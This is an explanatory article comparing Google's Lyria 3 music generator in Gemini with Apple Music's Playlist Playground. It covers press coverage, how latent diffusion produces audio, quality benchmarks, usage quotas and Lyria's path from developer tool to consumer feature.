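# Google and Apple's AI music features of February 2026: Lyria 3 in Gemini and Playlist Playground in Apple Music

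## What was announced in February 2026

On 16 February 2026, Apple released a beta (test version) of iOS 26.4, an update to the iPhone's operating system, to developers. Its Apple Music app included Playlist Playground, an AI feature that turns a written request into a playlist of 25 existing songs. On 18 February, Google began adding Lyria 3 to Gemini, its consumer AI assistant. Lyria 3 is an AI model from Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, that generates new music, with or without singing, from a description.

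Google launched its feature with *A new way to express yourself*, a post by two of its product managers (Yawili and Hamed Torres, 2026). It described 30-second tracks with lyrics and a cover picture, which adults could request in eight languages. Apple's feature became known largely through news sites that follow the company's betas. MacRumors' *Apple Music 'Playlist Playground' in iOS 26.4 Creates Playlists From Text Prompts* (2026) explained where to find it in the app and noted that only developers had iOS 26.4 at the time. Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates* lists Playlist Playground in the later public release, still labeled "beta". In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* that a successor to Lyria 3 had arrived in Gemini.

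### How the press joined the two

The idea that these were one development comes mostly from one news agency, Bloomberg. Its *Google Gemini, Apple Add Music-Focused Generative AI Features* (2026), published on the Wednesday, opened by saying that both companies were adding such features "to their core consumer apps" and described this as a sign that advanced AI tools were reaching mainstream use. The Star's *Google Gemini, Apple add music-focused generative AI features* reprinted the story at length in Malaysia, and DIGITIMES Asia's *Google, Apple add music-focused generative AI features* repeated the opening almost word for word in Taipei. ChannelNews' *Apple And Google Add AI Music Tools as Streaming Race Heats Up* changed "core" to "flagship" and added a streaming race to the headline. Because these outlets were picking up Bloomberg's story, the number that paired the launches is weak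 evidence that the launches belong together.

The Bloomberg story links the two companies less closely than its headline does. It introduces the Apple news with the word "Separately", and its main commercial explanation, the race with ChatGPT, concerns only Google. Audio tools could strengthen Google's consumer products while it competes with OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, "to win over users". For Apple, the story names a different rival, Spotify. Apple would be hard to fit into the ChatGPT race anyway, at least for playlists, because Apple Music already offered playlist generation through ChatGPT, as Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music’s iOS 26.4 beta introduces AI-powered playlist tool* pointed out. ChannelNews instead described both companies as moving into more direct competition with Spotify and YouTube Music, but Google owns YouTube Music.

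Neither Google's announcement nor Apple's release notes mention increasing the time people spend in the apps as an aim, and the Bloomberg story in The Star doesn't use the word "engagement". Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that Google's tracks were meant as "a fun, unique way to express yourself", not as masterpieces. This doesn't rule out engagement as a motive, since companies seldom announce that they want customers to spend longer in an app. There is somewhat better evidence that Google wanted revenue. Free users of Gemini could make 10 tracks a day and paying users between 20 and 100, and the Bloomberg story connected those limits with Google's effort to show investors that its AI products can raise revenue. A company can sell subscriptions without increasing the time people spend in its app, and vice versa.

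The music press, meanwhile, saw Apple and Google on opposite sides. In the dance-music magazine Mixmag, Ross's *Google gives Gemini the ability to make AI-generated music* (2026) contrasted Google's launch with efforts by Apple Music and the French streaming service Deezer to stop AI-generated music from earning money. The Next Web's *Google’s new music tool, Lyria 3 is here* (2026) also criticized Google, complaining that creative work had become "just another checkbox for a machine". Within a day, Apple had been presented both as Google's companion in AI music and as an opponent of AI music. These accounts are compatible because the two companies' features produce different things.

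### Making a recording and choosing one

Lyria 3 in Gemini generates new audio, while Playlist Playground in Apple Music selects existing recordings. Apple's feature is therefore better described as playlist generation than music generation.

If someone typed "a mellow song for a rainy train ride" into both products, Gemini would generate about half a minute of new audio, perhaps with lyrics written to suit the request. Apple Music would return a list of 25 existing recordings, all of which other subscribers can also play. The selection draws partly on the user's listening history, according to Engadget's *How to use Apple's Playlist Playground to make AI-generated mixes*, so another user might well get a different list from the same request.

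The two features are easy to confuse, perhaps partly because the same request can have two meanings. Someone who asks for "a song for a rainy train ride" may want a new song made or an existing one found, and people have long asked record-shop assistants and radio hosts to find songs for them.

Apple's feature does generate some text, though. Mikah Sargent, who presents a programme for the podcast network TWiT, tried it on air with a request for golden oldies with Motown vibes. In TWiT's *Hands-On Apple 231 transcript*, the resulting list includes "Please Mr. Postman" and "Baby Love", both recordings from the 1960s. The app also generated a title and a one-line description inviting the listener to "get groovy". It is less clear whether AI generates the cover. Bloomberg's story listed cover art among the things a playlist would include, and ChannelNews called the art AI-generated. According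 to MacRumors, however, the user can "select a cover", and Apple mentions only a title, a description and a list of tracks. Sargent picked a cover with a CD in the background from a set the app offered, and called the covers "auto generated", which might mean that an AI model drew them or merely that the app had placed the playlist's title on a stock design.

Playlist Playground uses AI to write text about music, and perhaps to make pictures to go with it, but it doesn't produce any music. Bloomberg's headline phrase, "music-focused generative AI", is only just defensible on that reading. The title of AllMind AI's item in an investors' news feed, *Google and Apple bring AI music creation to mainstream consumers*, is wrong about Apple. Wccftech's *Google Just Put Apple Music’s AI Shenanigans To Shame* correctly noted that Apple's AI compiles playlists while Google's builds whole tracks, but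 then judged Apple the loser. That comparison is odd because the features meet different needs, such as two hours of familiar hits for a party or a 30-second song about the user's own dog.

Two further cases mark the edges of the distinction:

- A playlist can contain AI-made music. Streaming services would have no need to cut off payments for such recordings if their catalogues held none. If Playlist Playground picked one, it would still be choosing an existing recording, and the generating would have happened earlier, in some other company's product.
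- New audio can contain an old song. A model may reproduce parts of the music it learned from, so a recording can be minutes old while its melody or words belong to someone else. In July 2026 a Munich court ruled against Suno, a company that sells AI music generation, over works its model had memorised and over its outputs, as Constantin reported. Yawili and Hamed Torres said that Google checks Lyria 3's tracks against existing content, and conceded that the approach "might not be foolproof".

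Playlist Playground is more fairly compared with other playlist generators, and Apple was late to offer one. Music Business Worldwide dates Amazon Music's version to April 2024 and Deezer's to July 2024. Spotify followed in December 2025, after more than a year of testing. Android Authority (2026) reported that Google's YouTube also announced AI playlists, for paying YouTube Music users, on 9 February, a week before Apple's beta.

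The difference also determines which disputes apply to each company. Apple's feature fills playlists with recordings whose owners can collect royalties, so the natural complaint is about whose music it chooses. A track from Lyria 3 has no earlier owner to pay. It instead raises the questions of what music Google trained the model on, whether Google had the right to use that music, and whether a listener who hears the track elsewhere can tell where it came from.

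### Who is involved

As platforms, Google and Apple can add features to apps people already have. Their streaming services, YouTube Music and Apple Music, compete for subscribers with Spotify, Amazon Music and Deezer. Streaming services depend on licences from record companies, which control the rights to a large share of well-known recordings. The three largest record companies are Universal, Sony and Warner. Independent musicians release their work without a record company, and few could negotiate alone with a firm the size of Google over the use of their recordings.

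Suno and Udio, the latter made by Uncharted Labs, are startups whose main product does what Gemini added as an extra feature. It uses an AI model to generate songs, including vocals, from a user's description. In 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued both startups for copyright infringement, alleging that they had trained their models on copyrighted recordings. By the time of Google's launch, according to the Bloomberg story in The Star, Warner had settled with Suno, and both Warner and Universal had reached agreements with Udio that let the app continue with licences and controls. The story listed no such deal for Sony. ChannelNews added that Warner's settlement with Suno is opt-in, so artists decide whether to license their voices and likenesses.

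Google's arrival gave Suno and Udio a competitor that did not need music generation to pay for itself. But Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3* said Google was positioning the tool for casual use, and its 30-second limit restricts anyone trying to make a complete song.

### Reach, adoption and engagement

Most of the excitement about the February launches was about size, and it tends to confuse reach, adoption and engagement. Reach is the number of people who could use a feature because it is in an app they already have. Adoption is the number who use the feature and keep using it. Engagement is how often and how long people use the whole product, so a feature raises it only if people use the product more than they would have without the feature.

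If an app with 1,000 users adds a music maker, the feature's reach is 1,000 on the first day, before anyone has used it. If 200 people try it in the first month and 30 are still making songs three months later, initial use is 200 and lasting adoption is 30, or 3 per cent of the reach. Engagement depends on the total time people spend in the app, which is 10,000 hours a month if each user averages 10 hours. If the 30 remaining music makers each spend two hours a month on songs instead of making pictures in the app, that total doesn't change. If the two hours are additional, it rises to 10,060 hours, a gain of 0.6 per cent.

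The last step is the hard one to measure. People who try a new feature are often already the heaviest users, so even if people who make songs spend more time in an app than everyone else, the songs may not be the reason. The company would have to compare them with similar users who did not have the feature.

A launch shows only how many people can use a feature, and the two features differed greatly in this. Apple's was first available to developers who had installed a beta. After the public release, it was still open only to Apple Music subscribers aged 13 or over in the United States, and only in English, according to Apple's support page. Launch coverage could not show how many of them adopted it, but a later anecdote is slight evidence that many did not notice it. TWiT's Sargent devoted an episode to Playlist Playground some time after its release because three or four acquaintances had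 never heard of it.

*Gemini’s Music Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the launch put Lyria 3 in front of hundreds of millions of people. In early 2026 Google was reporting more than 750 million monthly users for Gemini, while Suno reported about 2 million paying subscribers. If only one Gemini user in 375 made songs with it, Google would have as many people making songs as Suno has paying subscribers. But Gemini's total includes people who use the app for other tasks, such as drafting email, and some who are too young for the music feature or don't speak one of its eight languages, whereas Suno's 2 million are all paying for a music generator.

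## How Lyria 3 makes a track in Gemini

Google's example of a request for Lyria 3 was "a comical R&B slow jam about a sock finding their match". The request doesn't specify lyrics, a melody, a tempo or a singer, but Gemini returns a finished 30-second track with lyrics, vocals and a cover picture. Google has described the inputs and outputs fairly fully. It has published much less about the model itself, so an explanation of how the model works has to draw on a similar one whose developers documented it openly.

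### From the request to a shared file

The user selects "create music" in the Gemini app and types a request or starts from a template. *6 tips for prompting Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026) explains that Lyria chooses instruments to suit the genre if the user doesn't name any. For example, a request for 1950s jazz will probably produce saxophones and trumpets. The user can also ask for specific details, such as a gravelly voice or a quiet piano that builds into an explosive chorus.

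A photo or video can replace much of the description. Yawili and Hamed Torres suggested uploading pictures of a dog named Duncan to get a song about his hike in the woods. According to *Gemini’s Music Generator*, the app converts images and videos into text and passes the text to Lyria 3. Text is also the only input listed in Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), the model card (a short public document in which a developer describes a model). Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* describes a similar demonstration for developers, in which a Gemini model analyses a video and writes a music prompt, and Lyria composes from that prompt. If the app passes only text to Lyria 3, anything in Duncan's photos that the text omits can't influence the song.

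Lyria 3 then supplies the lyrics, which Google listed first among its improvements on earlier Lyria models. Users can instead type their own after the word "Lyrics:" and put backing vocals in parentheses. Lyria 3 probably produces the lyrics as text before it generates any singing. Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*, the developer guide to the current version, describes a planning step in which the model works out the intro, verses and chorus before it generates audio. Developers receive the lyrics as text along with the audio. Google hasn't disclosed whether one network writes both the words and the music.

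Google promised the track "in a matter of seconds", which is roughly consistent with an outside measurement. *TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues, 2026) timed several music generators. It accessed Google's through fal.ai, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Lyria 3 took 11.6 seconds on average to return 30 seconds of music, and Lyria 2 took 36.4. These times include queuing and download, so times in Gemini could be somewhat different.

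Finally, Google's image generator, Nano Banana, makes the cover art, and Google adds its inaudible SynthID watermark to the audio. The user can share a link to the song or download it as an MP3 or as an MP4 video that shows the cover art.

### How latent diffusion works

Lyria 3 generates audio by latent diffusion, which removes noise, step by step, from a compressed representation of sound. Google hasn't published the dimensions of its model, so the figures below come from Stable Audio 3, a family of music models from Stability AI. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) documents those models in detail. These figures illustrate the method, but Lyria's may be quite different.

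Digital audio is a long list of numbers. At 44.1 kHz, the usual rate and the one given in Google's current guide, a recording holds 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second for each of its two stereo channels. Thirty seconds take 30 × 44,100 × 2 = 2,646,000 numbers. At launch, The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Deepmind's Lyria 3* reported a rate of 48 kHz, which would take 2,880,000. Much of this data is repetitive, because a held note contains nearly the same wave hundreds of times a second.

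Developers therefore start by training an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress and restore audio. The encoder turns a recording into a much shorter sequence of numbers, called latents, and the decoder turns latents back into sound. In Stable Audio 3, each latent frame consists of 256 numbers and represents 4,096 measurements per channel, or about 93 milliseconds of audio. Half a minute of music becomes about 323 frames, or 82,688 numbers, 1/32 as many as in the original recording.

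Shortening the sequence reduces the work by more than that ratio because the network that generates the music is a transformer, which in its standard form compares every position in a sequence with every other. It makes about 104,000 comparisons each time for 323 positions, but would make about 1.75 trillion for the 1,323,000 positions of the uncompressed recording.

Next comes the noise. During training, the developers take the latents of a real recording and mix them with random numbers. *Adapting a Latent Audio Diffusion Model to Historical Guqin Recordings* (2026), which applies Stable Audio 3 to recordings of a Chinese zither, gives the formula for the mixture:

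$$\mathbf{z}_t = (1-t)\,\mathbf{z} + t\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ stands for the latents of the recording, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ for the noise, and $t$ for the share of noise, from 0 (the clean recording) to 1 (pure noise). Suppose one of the 82,688 numbers is 0.8 and its noise is −0.4. At $t$ = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. At $t$ = 0.75 it is −0.1, and little of the original is left.

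The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and a caption describing the recording. From these it has to work out how the noise differs from the music. Leaving out some extra inputs that Stable Audio 3 uses for length and editing, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v(\mathbf{z}_t, t, c) - (\boldsymbol{\epsilon} - \mathbf{z}) \big\|^2$$

where $v$ is the network's prediction and $c$ is the caption. In words, this is the average squared error between the predicted and the true difference. The true difference in the example is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Other diffusion models predict the noise alone, but this comes to much the same thing. Anyone who knows the mixture, the value of $t$ and the noise can calculate the music by simple algebra.

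To make a new track, the process runs the other way. It starts from 323 frames of pure noise, so there is no recording underneath waiting to come out. The network predicts the difference between this noise and a piece of music that would fit the request, and the program moves the numbers a small part of the way towards the music:

$$\mathbf{z}_{t-\Delta} = \mathbf{z}_t - \Delta\, v$$

Then the network predicts again from the slightly cleaner mixture. With eight equal steps, $\Delta$ is one eighth. If a number started at −0.4 and the network predicted −1.2 for it at every step, the number would rise by 0.15 each time and end at 0.8. In practice, the predictions change from step to step. When $t$ reaches 0, the decoder turns the finished latents into a sound wave.

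The network works in small steps because the mixture at the start contains no information about any particular song. A network that minimises squared error will then predict something like the average of all the slow jams it could have been, which is a blur. A small step favours some of these possibilities over others, so the next prediction can be more definite. Developers can reduce the number of steps with further training. Evans and colleagues did this partly by training their model against a second network that scored how realistic its output was, and the medium-sized Stable Audio 3 model needs only eight steps. On a powerful data-centre chip, it can produce more than six minutes of audio in 1.31 seconds.

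The request guides the music in the same way as the captions did in training. In Stable Audio 3, a separate language model turns the text into lists of numbers, which every layer of the transformer can use when processing each frame of music. Because the network has trained on many recordings with captions like "slow R&B", a request with those words shifts its predictions towards latents that decode into slow R&B. The starting noise determines much of the rest, which would explain why, as Google tells developers, the same prompt can give different results.

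### What Google has disclosed about Lyria 3

The model card describes the architecture in one sentence: "Lyria 3 utilizes latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents." The word "temporal" suggests a sequence of frames in time order, as in Stable Audio 3. Google doesn't give the number or size of the frames, the number of denoising steps or the size of the network. How Lyria 3 fits words to a melody is also unknown outside Google, although it is one of the features users notice most. Stable Audio 3 doesn't help explain it, because that model makes only instrumental music and sound effects.

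According to the card, Google trained Lyria 3 on audio with text captions "at different levels of detail". This probably helps the model handle both a five-word request and a paragraph about the bass line. Before training, Google removed duplicate recordings and filtered the audio for quality and safety. The source of the recordings is disputed.

Google also names several later kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning generally means continuing to train a model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback means generating many outputs, scoring them and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The "critic" is presumably another AI model. *Gemini's Music Generator* reasonably presented pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the three phases of Lyria 3's training, but Google lists them as ways of reducing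 risk, alongside data filtering and watermarking. The card therefore doesn't show how much they affect the way the music sounds.

### How good the tracks are

Google tested Lyria 3 with human listeners and automatic measures, and worked with music experts on a set of prompts covering genres, moods and instruments. According to the model card, Google looked at musical quality and aesthetics, vocal quality, audio fidelity (how clean the sound is) and prompt adherence (how well the track fits the request). The card gives results for only the last two. Lyria 3 "improved significantly" on Lyria 2 in fidelity, and tracks with lyrics followed both simple and complex instructions more accurately.

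The card includes no scores and no numbers of listeners or tracks. Google says that it sampled "several music generation models" for comparison but names only its own Lyria 2. Readers can't tell whether Lyria 3 was better or worse than Suno, or whether the singing had improved. Taste makes music hard to grade, and *Inside Lyria 3, Google's music generation model*, an episode of Google's podcast Google AI: Release Notes, covers the importance of "vibe" in human evaluations. But other developers have published figures. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), on a Chinese competitor, describes a blind test with 50 raters with music-making experience. They preferred Qwen-Music to Suno V5 in 55.4 per cent of comparisons and to the newer Suno V5.5 in 50.3 per cent, practically a tie. That company was also testing its own product, but it made a claim that others can check.

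In an independent test, Lyria 3 seemed to follow instructions better than its predecessor, which supports part of Google's claim. Adorni and colleagues took 100 commercially released tracks, had software describe each one, and used prompts based on the descriptions to generate 2,000 clips with each of 13 systems. They measured how closely the clips matched the descriptions and the original tracks in general meaning, genre, tempo and tone colour. Lyria 3 scored 0.634 overall, compared with 0.585 for Lyria 2. It was effectively tied with Stable Audio 2.5 (0.634) and Stable Audio 3 (0.631). The test involved no human listeners and didn't include Suno. The researchers also used software to remove any singing before they compared the tracks, so the results can't confirm Google's more specific claim about songs with lyrics.

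The best evidence of listeners' preferences comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a blind test in which evaluators hear two tracks made from the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The company turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system best known from chess. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often listeners will prefer one model's track to the other's.

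In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* ranked Suno v6 first among models that make songs with singing, with a score of 1,144. Lyria 3.5 was fifth at 1,051 and Lyria 3 Pro, the earlier version for longer songs, was sixth at 1,048, each with a margin of error of 18 points. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a 93-point gap means listeners would prefer Suno v6 to Lyria 3.5 about 63 per cent of the time.

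The instrumental ranking is older and used votes from users of the company's website. On Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* in September, Lyria 3 Pro scored 1,102 and Lyria 2 scored 1,000, so listeners would choose the newer model about 64 per cent of the time. These scores support Google's claim of progress better than anything in its model card. Mureka V9, from another specialist in AI music, led with 1,177, and Suno V5.5 was close behind.

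Neither ranking is conclusive about how good Gemini's tracks were in February, because neither includes the version that makes 30-second clips. Artificial Analysis asks for songs of about three minutes from models that can make them. Evaluators can vote after hearing only 10 seconds of each track, so a song that gets much worse in its second minute could still do well. The ratings suggest that Google's models are good but not the best.

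### The rules at launch

Adults could use the feature in eight languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese. Daily quotas depended on the user's plan, according to Google's help pages. In March, paying subscribers got three-minute tracks from Lyria 3 Pro, and Android Authority reported that these had separate quotas.

| Plan | 30-second tracks a day | Three-minute tracks a day (from March) |
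|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 | none at first |
| Google AI Plus | 20 | 10 |
| Google AI Pro | 50 | 20 |
| Google AI Ultra | 100 | 50 |

A free user could therefore make five minutes of music a day, and an Ultra subscriber could make 50 minutes of short clips plus two and a half hours of longer songs. By June, Google had replaced these fixed limits with a general allowance for everything a person does in Gemini, which more demanding features use up faster. A Plus subscriber has twice the standard allowance and a Pro subscriber four times. The published limits no longer show how many songs a user can make.

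If a request names an artist, Gemini treats the name as "broad creative inspiration" and aims for a similar style or mood, but Google says the model doesn't mimic artists. Google is stricter with developers, and its filters block prompts that ask for a specific artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics.

The other rule applies after generation, when Google's filters compare the track with existing content. The filters could catch a song that copies a known melody, if they recognise melodies. Google hasn't explained what they compare, how close a match has to be, or how often they stop a track. A general resemblance in style would presumably pass, since Google deliberately allows it. If the filters miss a track that may violate someone's rights, Google relies on that person to report it, which they can do only if they come across it.

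### What Lyria 3.5 changes

Lyria 3.5 reached Gemini in September, and for most users the biggest difference is length. A track can now last up to three minutes, according to Google's product page, *Lyria 3.5*, and the new version is open to free users as well as subscribers. Three minutes is long enough for two verses, a repeated chorus and perhaps a bridge.

The app also requires less skill at writing prompts. Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026) describes a choice between vocal and instrumental music, a selection of genres, and new templates for things like birthday songs and background music. Users can also paste in their own lyrics and label the verses.

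Google also says the music itself is better. When it first released Lyria 3.5 in July, in Google Flow Music, a music-making product, Google (2026) announced richer melodies, better lyrics, more expressive singing and easier control of tempo and duration, again without publishing scores. Artificial Analysis's listener rankings show little sign of improvement. The 3 points between Lyria 3.5 and Lyria 3 Pro in the vocal ranking are well within the margin of error, and in September's instrumental ranking Lyria 3.5 was 17 points behind Lyria 3 Pro. Users of the free version may still hear an improvement, because they are moving up from the 30-second model, which the rankings leave out.

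Developers can control the track more finely by tagging lyrics as verse, chorus or bridge, supplying up to 10 images, and specifying what should happen at what time. For example, a prompt could have the sock lose its partner in a verse from 0:10 to 0:30 and find it again in a chorus from 0:30 to 0:50, when the drums come in. Google still offers developers the 30-second model and recommends testing prompts on it before generating a whole song.

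The main limitation of this developer version is that it can't revise a track. Each request produces a complete track, and a developer can't follow it with "keep everything, but change the last line". Sending the prompt again with a new last line may also change the tune and the singer. Latent diffusion can support such edits. Stable Audio 3 can regenerate a chosen stretch of a recording and leave the rest alone because its developers trained it to fill gaps in existing latents.

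## How Lyria went from developer tool to consumer feature

People outside Google used Lyria for more than two years before a Lyria model appeared in Gemini. Video makers and musicians got access first, and software developers followed in 2025. The usual account of a developer tool becoming a consumer feature is therefore only partly accurate.

### A hundred creators and nine voices

Google announced the first Lyria model on 16 November 2023, together with Dream Track, an experiment in YouTube Shorts (Google DeepMind, *Transforming the future of music creation*, 2023). A creator typed in a topic and picked one of nine recording artists who had agreed to take part, including Charlie Puth, Sia and T-Pain. Lyria then generated a soundtrack of up to 30 seconds, with lyrics, a backing track and an imitation of the chosen artist's voice.

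YouTube offered Dream Track only to "a small group of select US creators" (*An early look at the possibilities as we experiment with AI*), roughly 100 people according to Michigan Public (2023). These creators made videos rather than software. Dream Track could copy the voices of artists who had given permission, which Gemini's users still can't do. Gemini treats an artist's name as loose inspiration.

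YouTube widened access to Dream Track in stages. In 2024, Neowin reported that a small group of creators could now use it to make instrumental soundtracks. It later opened to users across the United States, according to an early version of YouTube's help page *Create AI-generated soundtrack in Shorts with Dream Track*. They could use it in the main YouTube app, which accepted prompts of up to 50 characters, or in YouTube Create, a separate video-editing app.

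Other YouTube users could reuse a Dream Track soundtrack in their own Shorts, but nobody could download the soundtrack by itself, so the music mostly stayed on YouTube, with a text label showing it was made with Dream Track. A Gemini track is an ordinary file that the user can post anywhere, which is probably as big a change as the larger audience.

### The musicians' tools

The 2023 announcement also covered tools for professionals, including ones for turning a hummed tune into a guitar riff or keyboard chords into a choir. Artists, songwriters and producers in YouTube's Music AI Incubator, a group that worked with the company on AI, were to test them. Google later offered musicians similar tools in Music AI Sandbox.

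By October 2024, some of this technology was also available to amateurs. Google DeepMind's *New generative AI tools open the doors of music creation* (2024) listed it in Music AI Sandbox, YouTube Shorts and MusicFX DJ, a web tool for mixing generated music live. In May 2025, Google added a note saying that these tools now ran on Lyria and Lyria RealTime, a version that generates music continuously while the user changes the instructions. It is unclear from the note which of the tools used Lyria in 2024.

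Google expanded access to the Sandbox again in April 2025 (*Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access*, 2025). It has since said that the musicians who used the Sandbox helped shape Lyria 3. Wyclef Jean, one of Google's partners, used Lyria while developing the song "Back From Abu Dhabi".

### Developers get Lyria 2

Google Cloud added Lyria to Vertex AI, its paid platform for companies and developers, on 9 April 2025, almost 17 months after Dream Track began. Access was still limited to customers Google approved. *Vertex AI is now the only platform with generative media models* (Barkley, 2025) described the release as a "preview with allowlist" and told interested customers to contact their account representative. The post was written for businesses that wanted music for advertising campaigns, shops or podcasts without paying to license existing recordings.

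At Google's developer conference on 20 May, Collins (2025) announced wider access to Lyria 2 in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools*. FutureFive Australia reported that month that the model was generally available on Vertex AI. Google Cloud's specification sheet, *Lyria 2*, however, gives a release date of 27 October 2025, which may refer to a later revision. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* listed the price as $0.06 per 30 seconds.

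Of the Lyria versions, Lyria 2 best fits the pattern of release to developers first. Google sold it to developers in May 2025. In September, YouTube used it in Speech to Song, a feature for video makers that turns dialogue from eligible videos into soundtracks for Shorts, as PPC Land and Music Business Worldwide reported.

### Making a clip on Vertex AI and in Gemini

According to Google Cloud's *Lyria*, the guide for Lyria 2, a newcomer to Vertex AI had to:

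1. create a Google Cloud account;
2. create a project, the unit in which Google Cloud groups a customer's settings and usage;
3. switch on the Vertex AI programming interface for that project;
4. open Media Studio in the web console, choose Lyria, describe the music in US English and click "Generate".

The result was a 32.8-second instrumental clip. This route required no programming, so Vertex AI wasn't strictly for developers only. But to build Lyria into another product, a developer working from their own computer had to install Google's command-line software, sign in through it and send the prompt as a coded request. The reply contained the audio as a long string of text, which the developer's program had to decode into a sound file.

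In Gemini, a signed-in adult selects "Create music" from the tools menu and describes the song. Google Workspace's *Create custom soundtracks with Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (2026) suggested turning a "welcome to the team" email into a track. Employers and schools that manage accounts can switch the feature off, but other users have nothing to set up. Vertex AI requires a cloud project, which is not hard for a programmer to create, but few people would create one just to make a birthday song.

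The price was a smaller obstacle. Google Cloud gives new customers $300 in credit, enough for 5,000 Lyria 2 clips at six cents each. Prices have also fallen since then, at least per minute of music. The current list, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, uses a new name for Vertex AI and charges for each track:

| Model | Length of a track | Price of a track | Price per minute of music |
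|---|---|---|---|
| Lyria 2 | 32.8 seconds | $0.06 | 11 cents |
| Lyria 3 | 30 seconds | $0.04 | 8 cents |
| Lyria 3 Pro | up to 184 seconds | $0.08 | 2.6 cents at full length |

A full song from Lyria 3 Pro costs only twice as much as a 30-second clip. Google charges the same two prices through the Gemini API, its other developer interface, and offers no free tier there for either Lyria 3 model.

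Gemini's users pay nothing per track. At launch, a free user could make 10 clips a day, which would have cost a developer $0.40, or $12 over 30 days. By March, an Ultra subscriber could make 100 clips and 50 long tracks a day, worth $8 at developer prices. Few people would want that many songs, and Google's developer prices may be well above what it spends to generate the music, so a free user who makes a song now and then probably costs Google very little.

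Developers can generate many more clips than free Gemini users in return for the fee and the extra work. Google's standard limit for Lyria 2 is 10 requests a minute, and each request can return up to four clips. A program could therefore, in principle, produce 40 clips a minute, reaching a free Gemini user's original daily allowance in 15 seconds.

### Lyria 3 reaches consumers first

Google reversed the order with Lyria 3, releasing it to consumers before developers. The model came to Gemini on 18 February 2026, and Yawili and Hamed Torres announced the same day that YouTube was adding it to Dream Track and extending Dream Track beyond the United States. Shorts creators also got it free, according to *Gemini’s Music Generator*. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* date the public preview for developers to 25 March, five weeks after the Gemini release.

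Dream Track's expansion excluded the European Economic Area (the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). A later version of YouTube's help page describes the tool as open to creators everywhere else, which includes the United Kingdom. Google Workspace's notice about Gemini described music generation as available globally and mentioned no such exception.

The developer release included more than Gemini's users had received in February. Google's *Lyria 3 Pro* introduced a version for tracks of up to three minutes, available on Vertex AI and through the Gemini API. Gupta and Miyara (2026) recommended this version to Google Cloud's customers for complete compositions and the 30-second model for quick drafts and social media. Other companies could now build products on either model. PPC Land reported that in July the marketing software company Typeface added soundtracks made with Lyria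 to its video tool, which matches the music to a video's length and tone.

Google kept selling developers access to Lyria when it turned to consumers, and gave them newer models at lower prices per minute. But developers no longer had priority, since any adult using Gemini in a supported language could try Lyria 3 before most developers could build anything with it.

Consumers got the three-minute tracks in stages:

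- In March, Google opened them to Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers and to some business customers. It also began adding both Lyria 3 models to Google Vids, its video-making app.
- On 9 April, it added Google AI Plus subscribers, along with cheaper business plans, more schools and nonprofit organisations, as announced in Google Workspace's *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini app* (2026).
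- Free users of Gemini had to wait for Lyria 3.5 in September.

### From ProducerAI to Flow Music

Gemini's music feature is for casual use, and Google needed something else for people who want to work on a song. On 24 February, six days after the Gemini launch, *ProducerAI* (Roman, 2026) announced that a music-making service of that name was joining Google Labs, its home for experimental products. A purchase of some kind seems likely, because the post welcomes ProducerAI "to Google" and mentions a "fusing of teams", but it doesn't state that Google bought the company or give a price.

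Making music in ProducerAI involves more back-and-forth than in Gemini. A user might ask for a lo-fi beat, then for more reverb, heavier bass or different lyrics. Users can also describe a new instrument or effect, which the service builds as a small app that others can share and adapt. ProducerAI had free and paid plans, was available worldwide and already ran on a preview version of Lyria 3. At least one outside team had probably been working with the model before developers in general could.

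By May, Google had renamed the service Google Flow Music. In *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists*, Forsgren (2026), one of the bandmates who founded the service, announced a partnership with Believe, which develops artists' careers and distributes their music. Believe would offer Flow Music to its own artists and to those of TuneCore, its service for musicians who release their own songs. Believe and TuneCore would also choose a group of artists and producers to meet Google's product team every week and influence what it built. Google says it doesn't claim ownership of original content made with Flow Music.

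The partnership shortens the route from an AI model to Spotify. Flow Music makes full songs, and Google is offering it through Believe, a distributor, to people who already have a way to release recordings on streaming services. Forsgren presented it as help with original work, such as trying out lyrics or exploring a direction for an album, and many musicians may use it only for that.

Flow Music, the product for musicians, was also the first to get Lyria 3.5, on 29 July. According to PPC Land, the model appeared in the Gemini API's changelog about five weeks later, on 3 September, and Google announced it for all Gemini users the next day. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's developer documentation, listed the developer version as a public preview.

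### Gemini's audience

Lyria's reach had grown from roughly 100 creators in 2023 to a large share of Gemini's users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 750 million monthly users for the app on 4 February 2026, two weeks before the music launch. PPC Land reports more than 900 million for May and 950 million for the second quarter. In August, *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what's next* (Li, 2026) reported that Gemini had passed a billion, the 14th Google product to do so.

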